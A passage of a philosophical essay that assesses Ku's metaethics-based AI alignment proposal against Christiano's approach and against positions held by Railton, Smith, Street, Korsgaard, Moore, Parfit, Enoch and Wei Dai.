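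In 2021 Ku criticized Christiano's method for simulating the whole person, including all their biases. The simulated people might grow wiser, but they might also keep their moral blind spots, slowly go insane in their strange surroundings, or develop values that no longer reflect the originals'. Ku expected clever safeguards to be "epicycles trying to correct for garbage input", and thought it cleaner to understand normative reasoning precisely and extrapolate from that alone.

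This criticism is hard to reconcile with Ku's own specification. Ku had said in 2019 that, because the brain is so messy, "we can only simulate many continuations and aggregate them". Those continuations can also stagnate or go mad, and agential identity is a safeguard against this.

Christiano's simulated person reports a value that nobody outside the simulation evaluates, so the person slowly going mad could spoil the whole result. Ku's AI compares many continuations and can give the mad ones almost no weight. But the weights only set the relative influence of the continuations that the simulation supplies. If the conditions of the simulation distort all of them equally and so halve each one's agential identity, every product also halves and each continuation's share of the total stays the same.

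A further difficulty is that the AI needs the person's criteria to score a continuation for optimality, yet Ku turned to simulation because working directly with extracted criteria had failed. The best defence, which Ku does not offer, is that checking is often easier than deriving. A teacher can recognize a valid step in a proof without being able to find the whole proof, and an AI might be able to check that a change satisfies Mara's standard even if it can't calculate everything the standard implies. If the brain is so messy that even single changes are hard to judge, the weights will be unreliable too, and Ku's method loses much of its advantage over Christiano's. Christiano's proposal also has the merit of leaving the simulated person free to conclude that Ku's theory of criteria is wrong.

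### People who want to freeze their views

The commenter who preferred Christiano's scheme also asked Ku about status games, in which people gain or lose standing through the views they express. The commenter suspected that people's fundamental norms leave their moral views largely undetermined, and that these games influence them heavily. Many people may currently want to freeze their views and avoid further reflection.

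Ku agreed that people's moral views often fail to follow from correct reasoning about their norms, but said this is no problem for the theory, because it follows the correct reasoning and avoids the distortions. That reply works well for a status game that pushes someone into new views. It is less convincing when someone's views freeze, because there is then no change to count as a distortion.

Suppose Mara refuses to question her loyalty to the town because her friends would shun her if she did. She then follows continuation B, which keeps its agential identity of 0.9 because her values have not changed. Only its low optimality counts against it. If the social pressure changes the likelihoods of A, B and C to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, A's share drops to 26% and favouritism wins. Equal treatment would win only if B's optimality were below 0.1 instead of 0.3. For the promise in the reply to hold,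 Ku's formula would have to penalize low optimality much more heavily or give likelihood less influence. Neither change would help if Mara's norms do leave the matter open, since lines of reasoning that satisfied them equally well could then reach different conclusions.

In that case Mara freezes her views against her own standards, but someone else might do so because of theirs. Suppose Mara's brother has a criterion that one should stay faithful to what one's community taught, and he ranks it above any objection to arbitrary distinctions. Refusing to reconsider satisfies his criteria, so B would score high for optimality as well as agential identity. On Ku's view, favouritism would then be part of what he ought to value, unless another of his criteria outweighed this one.

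The AI could try to tell the two apart by looking at continuations in which nobody is watching. If Mara becomes willing to think once her friends can no longer punish her, her refusal was due to the status game. Her brother would still refuse in those continuations.

The brother's criterion may come from a status game he played as a boy. Agential identity does not account for this, because it measures changes from his present state. Some philosophers of autonomy would also consider how he acquired the criterion. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes "structural" accounts such as Frankfurt's from "procedural" accounts such as Christman's and Mele's, which consider whether a person's attitudes came about through their own reasoning. Ku applies this kind of test to every future change but accepts the starting point as it is. The brother can give up his criterion if he has another that counts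 against standards acquired under pressure. Otherwise, Ku's procedure will treat the loyalty that others pressed on him as his own.

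## How the account compares with positions in academic metaethics

Ku's verdict on Mara's brother is about what he ought to value, and not only about what he would come to value after more thought. Ku held a theory linking the two before the AI safety literature appeared. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku recalls having been ready to explain "my reductionist metaethics" to other philosophers, and says that readers can appreciate the theory without accepting any claim about dangerous machines. The argument behind it, in a reconstruction that is not Ku's own wording, has three steps:

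1. What an agent ought to do or value is what its own higher-order decision criteria would support if it followed them well.
2. Facts about what those criteria are, and what they would support, are natural facts.
3. So facts about what an agent ought to do or value are natural facts.

The conclusion follows only if the first step states an identity. If a bell always rang exactly at noon, the fact that it was ringing would be different from the fact that it was noon. Someone could likewise accept that Mara's criteria always point to what she ought to value, yet deny that "her criteria point to it" and "she ought to value it" state the same fact.

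Ku supports the second step with functionalism about the mind and with Pearl's causal models. Ku defines "followed well" as maximizing the agent's higher-order utility, so the phrase is not meant as a value judgement. A value judgement might still enter earlier, because the AI favors interpretations that make a person look reasonable. The code can define reasonableness mathematically, but a critic can ask whether choosing that definition is a judgement about how people ought to think. Ku would probably say that the definition only spells out what we mean by "belief".

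### Reflective equilibrium

Ku is officially neutral on what people's criteria contain. Unofficially, Ku suspects that they "amount to some specification of reflective equilibrium" (*New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*). Reflective equilibrium is a state in which someone has adjusted their principles and particular judgments until they fit together.

The political philosopher John Rawls developed the method of reflective equilibrium from 1951 onwards. As Michael Smith describes it in *The Ethics of Agency* (2025), one starts with a confident judgment about a case, looks for a principle that supports it, and tests the principle on other cases. If a principle and a judgment conflict, one gives up whichever inspires less confidence.

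Mara might hold that she should treat everyone alike, yet feel sure she may buy her nephew a birthday present without buying one for every child in town. She could limit the principle to money she handles for other people. The narrower principle still counts against her favouritism in awarding grants, so she has to revise it again or change her mind about the grants. Rawls calls the stopping point narrow if she has considered only her own ideas, and wide if she has also worked through the principles and reasons of others in her community.

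Rawls thinks that people can justify their moral beliefs by reaching reflective equilibrium, without taking any position in metaethics. For Ku, if the guess about Mara's criteria is right, the belief she reaches in equilibrium about what she ought to value is justified, and it is also true because her criteria lead to it.

In a draft titled *Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems*, Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, gives some grounds for doubting the guess. Dai suggests that careful, sceptical philosophy may be a historical accident found only in English-speaking countries, and that most people learn a philosophy when young and never question it. One of Dai's examples is filial piety in China, which became so extreme that people admired someone who had cut off a piece of their own flesh to make broth for a sick parent.

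If most people never seek equilibrium, it seems odd to call it their standard. Ku could answer that the standard is implicit, and that even people who have never read philosophy drop a view when shown that it contradicts another. How often they do so is an empirical question. Because Ku stays neutral here, the official theory survives even if the guess is wrong.

### Railton and Smith on idealized desire

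The positions Ku names in these posts are reductionism and reflective equilibrium. Ku does not make the comparisons below with Railton, Smith, Street and Korsgaard.

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realize he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. An improved Lonnie, with full and vivid knowledge of his condition and no errors of reasoning, would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. According to Railton, that makes clear fluids good for him.

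In Railton's theory, as in Ku's, the idealized person is Lonnie himself, but Railton chooses the standard for improving him, while Ku would use Lonnie's own. The two theories will usually agree, since nearly everyone objects to wanting something because of a mistake. They could differ for a believer whose deepest standard is to trust a revelation and ignore evidence against it.

Railton allows different people's improved selves to want different things. He explains moral rightness separately, as what would be rational from a social point of view that gives equal weight to everyone's interests. He accepts that a rational person might have no reason to care about what is morally right. Ku's design also has an individual stage and a social one, but its social welfare function defines the AI's goal, not the meaning of "morally right".

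Smith's earlier book *The Moral Problem* (1994) is closer to Ku's guess about reflective equilibrium. Smith holds that you have a reason to do something if your fully rational self would want you to do it in your actual circumstances. This self has the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has made its desires coherent and unified. Smith adds that such reasons exist only if all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances.

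On Smith's 1994 account, normative reasons exist only if all fully rational agents would eventually agree about them. Ku, who mostly rejects universal norms, does not require this agreement. On Ku's account, permanent disagreement between fully rational agents would only mean that they ought to value different things. Smith's requirement fits the way people argue about morality, as if one answer were correct for everybody. Ku's theory has the advantage that what a person ought to do does not depend on whether every possible rational being would agree with them.

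### Street's and Korsgaard's constructivism

Constructivists hold that truths about what we ought to do arise from the standpoint of agents who make choices. In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), Sharon Street says that something is a reason for you if the judgment that it is one survives scrutiny by your other judgments about reasons. The rules of scrutiny come from what it is to judge that something is a reason. Suppose someone says he has to catch a train, and knows he will miss it unless he runs, but sees no reason at all to run. Street would say he doesn't really judge that he has to catch it.

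Street's view is the closest to Ku's. Street tests each person's judgments from that person's own standpoint and does not expect everyone's judgments to converge. But she allows any of a person's judgments about reasons to count against any other, while Ku gives special authority to the criteria by which people revise their values. Ku also looks for those criteria in the causal workings of the brain, so a person can have a criterion without ever having made the corresponding judgment.

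Christine Korsgaard argues for a universal conclusion from a similar starting point. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she says that reflective agents must decide whether a desire gives them a reason before acting on it, and that they decide by thinking of themselves as, for example, a parent or a citizen. She argues that such roles matter to them only because they need some conception of themselves to act for reasons. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity and, because reasons are public in the way that language is, the humanity of others too.

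On Korsgaard's view, agents idealize themselves by a standard built into agency, and all of them converge on basic moral requirements. Ku's procedure does not rule this out. If Korsgaard is right and the simulations follow people's reasoning correctly, each person's simulation should lead towards respect for others, and the AI would find a convergence that Ku did not expect.

### An agent with coherent and cruel criteria

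The hardest test for Ku's relativism is someone whose criteria consistently endorse cruelty. Street discusses an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, in which an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula wants above all to torture people and makes no factual or logical mistakes. Korsgaard would say he has failed to see what his own agency commits him to. Railton could say that torture is morally wrong even if it is good for Caligula. Street accepts that Caligula has most reason to torture, and Ku's first step leads to the same conclusion.

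Street softens the conclusion by pointing out how strange such a person would be. Real tyrants usually have false beliefs, or standards that they apply to everyone but themselves. If human criteria overlap as much as Ku expects, most cruel people probably have some criterion that counts against their cruelty, though a particular person might not.

Ku's AI would not serve Caligula alone. Suppose the only two outcomes are a world with torture, which he ranks first, and a world without it, which 99 other people rank first. By the distance measure from the example of Ana, Ben and Cleo, a compromise that put torture first would differ from 99 people's rankings, while the opposite compromise would differ only from his. Compromising this way protects his victims, but it would favor torture if most people were like him, and it doesn't change what he ought to do.

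Mara could still oppose Caligula and condemn him by her own standards, but she could not truthfully tell him that he had misunderstood his own reasons. Smith describes how a similar limit weakened support for emotivism, the view that basic moral judgments express desires and are neither true nor false. After the Second World War, many philosophers could not believe that the Allies and the Nazis merely had different basic desires. Ku's theory leaves more room for argument than emotivism, because it allows that a Nazi may be wrong about what his own criteria support. But against a perfectly coherent Nazi, it would eventually leave no further arguments to make, as emotivism does.

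Smith also shows that reflective equilibrium does not avoid this problem. Two people who start from different intuitions can both reach equilibrium, and abhorrent judgments may survive. Under Rawls's method, someone may therefore be justified in holding an abhorrent belief. The result is worse for Ku, because on Ku's account it would be a true belief about what that person ought to value.

### Moore's open question and Parfit's objection

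G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) contains the classic objection to views like Ku's. It seems sensible to ask whether Mara ought to value equal treatment even if her criteria support it, whereas it is silly to ask whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore thought that any definition of goodness in natural terms would leave a sensible question like the one about Mara, and concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

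One reply is that two words can refer to the same thing without having the same meaning. "This is water, but is it H₂O?" was a sensible question before chemists answered it. Another reply is that a correct analysis may be hard to recognize. This fits Ku's view that conceptual analysis turns unclear questions into well-defined empirical or mathematical ones, since there would be little point in doing such analysis if it were always obvious.

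An unobvious analysis should become more convincing as people think about it, though, and many people would still ask whether Caligula ought to torture, however well they understood his criteria. Ku could explain their doubt by saying that they know what Caligula's criteria support but have switched to judging by their own. This plausibly explains why the question seems open, but it implies that they are no longer asking what Caligula ought to do in Ku's sense.

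Derek Parfit's objection in *On What Matters* (2011) is mainly about kinds of fact, rather than the meanings of words. He thinks normative facts could no more be natural facts than rivers could be sonnets. In one of his cases, you are in a burning hotel and can save your life only by jumping into a canal. A naturalist might say that the fact that you ought to jump is the same as the fact that jumping would best fulfil your informed desires. Parfit replies that the fact about your desires is psychological, and that whether you ought to jump is a further question.

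Reductionists often answer with the example of heat, which is molecular motion even though people once had no idea of this and the two still seem very different. Parfit responds that the old concept of heat left a gap for science to fill, because it meant roughly "whatever property has these effects". He finds no such gap in the concept of a reason, which he thinks nobody can define in other terms. Ku's theory implies that there is such a gap, and that "what I ought to value" means something like "whatever my standards for deciding would support". The dispute is therefore about what people mean by "ought", and Parfit's examples are some evidence for his view because many people hear a difference in them.

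Parfit's view has its own problem, which Street describes in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Evolution favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If normative facts are independent of our attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the attitudes to match the facts. Ku's account doesn't require this coincidence because it makes the facts depend on the attitudes. But this shows only that Ku's kind of normative fact is easier to know about. If Parfit is right about what "ought" means and there are no facts of the kind he describes, then nobody ought to do anything.

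### Why idealize at all

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raises the separate question of why anyone who bases value on attitudes should appeal to improved attitudes rather than actual ones. We use a working clock to find out the time because it tracks the time, which doesn't depend on the clock. Someone who thinks that nothing has value independently of our attitudes cannot say that improved attitudes track value better. The improvement may then look like a device for avoiding embarrassing results, such as the conclusion that milk is good for Lonnie.

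This is awkward for Railton, who chooses the conditions of improvement himself. Ku can reply that people's own standards require the improvement. Mara already thinks that some of her wants may rest on poor reasons, so she would be correcting them by her own standards. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) similarly says that the usual conditions of full information, time to think and freedom from pressure "are themselves meta-preferences". It adds that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones, which suggests that even a préference for unemotional deliberation needs to be justified.

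However, the reply covers only what the agent's criteria endorse, and Ku's procedure also gives more weight to likelier continuations and combines them using a social welfare function. Mara might think that the probability of a line of thought has no bearing on how much it should count. Enoch could then ask why probability affects what she ought to value. Ku could let Mara's criteria settle this too, but the AI would still need a method, fixed in advance, for working out what her criteria endorse.

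### Building an AI on a disputed theory

Dai was probably the commenter who objected in 2021 to Ku's strong metaethical assumptions, and Dai's later draft returns to the same concerns about status games and overconfidence. Ku replied that the system would check the programmed theory against people's concept of "ought" and might also find cases where people ought to revise the concept to fit the theory. Ideally, a system that began with an adequate theory would eventually correct itself and reach the right one. Ku would also have people examine the AI's reasoning and its solutions to unrelated philosophical problems.

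This could correct some errors, but perhaps not the most basic ones. Suppose Parfit is right and "reason" expresses a concept that nobody can define in other terms. Ku's metasemantics builds all content from sense data and their logical and causal combinations, so an interpreter using it cannot attribute Parfit's concept to anyone. It would conclude that people mean something natural by "reason", or that they mean nothing definite. The system could reach Parfit's view only by first revising its metasemantics, and Ku does not say what would prompt that.

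It is also unclear what such a check could justify. In *Against metasemantics-first moral epistemology*, Hambly and Yeo (2025) argue that when an argument starts from a theory of what moral words are about and ends with a conclusion in normative ethics, the justification for its premises does not carry over to the conclusion.

In a standard example of such a failure, you see a football go into a net, infer that a team has scored, and infer from this that a match is in progress. But seeing the ball go in is evidence of a goal only if you already have reason to think you are watching a match and not a practice session. Ku's AI might similarly infer that Mara should treat applicants equally from a theory of what "ought" refers to and facts about her brain. If people accept the theory partly because it gives the right answer in cases like hers, it can't provide independent support for that answer.

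The AI's conclusion might still be true. But if it recommended something that seemed terrible, people would have to decide whether to trust the theory or their own judgment. Examining the AI's work on unrelated problems could help, since success there would be some evidence that it reasons well.

Dai's *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025) explains why people tend to trust such theories too much. As an intern at a software company, Dai had to test a random number generator that a colleague had invented. Dai had no experience of breaking such systems but quickly found a way to predict its output, and the inventor gave it up. Cryptographers learn from episodes like this not to rely on their own untested designs. Philosophers rarely suffer such a clear defeat, because someone shown an unwelcome implication of their theory can simply accept it, for example by agreeing that Caligula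 ought to torture.

One reader objected that cryptography would make no progress if researchers took Dai's advice. But Dai warns against deploying a theory or building highly consequential systems on it, not against proposing one. Publishing a prototype for others to criticize, as Ku did, is consistent with this warning.

Dai also suggests that designers explain why their scheme would turn out at least acceptably under each plausible metaethical theory. Ku's scheme does fairly well if Street or Korsgaard is right. Under emotivism, people's basic values could not be mistaken, so the AI would be correcting errors that did not exist, though in ways people would favour by their own standards. The danger is greatest if there are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's criteria. The AI could still do well if people's criteria required following such truths and their simulated selves found them.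 Otherwise it would pursue the wrong goal, and the check on people's concept of "ought" might not reveal the mistake.
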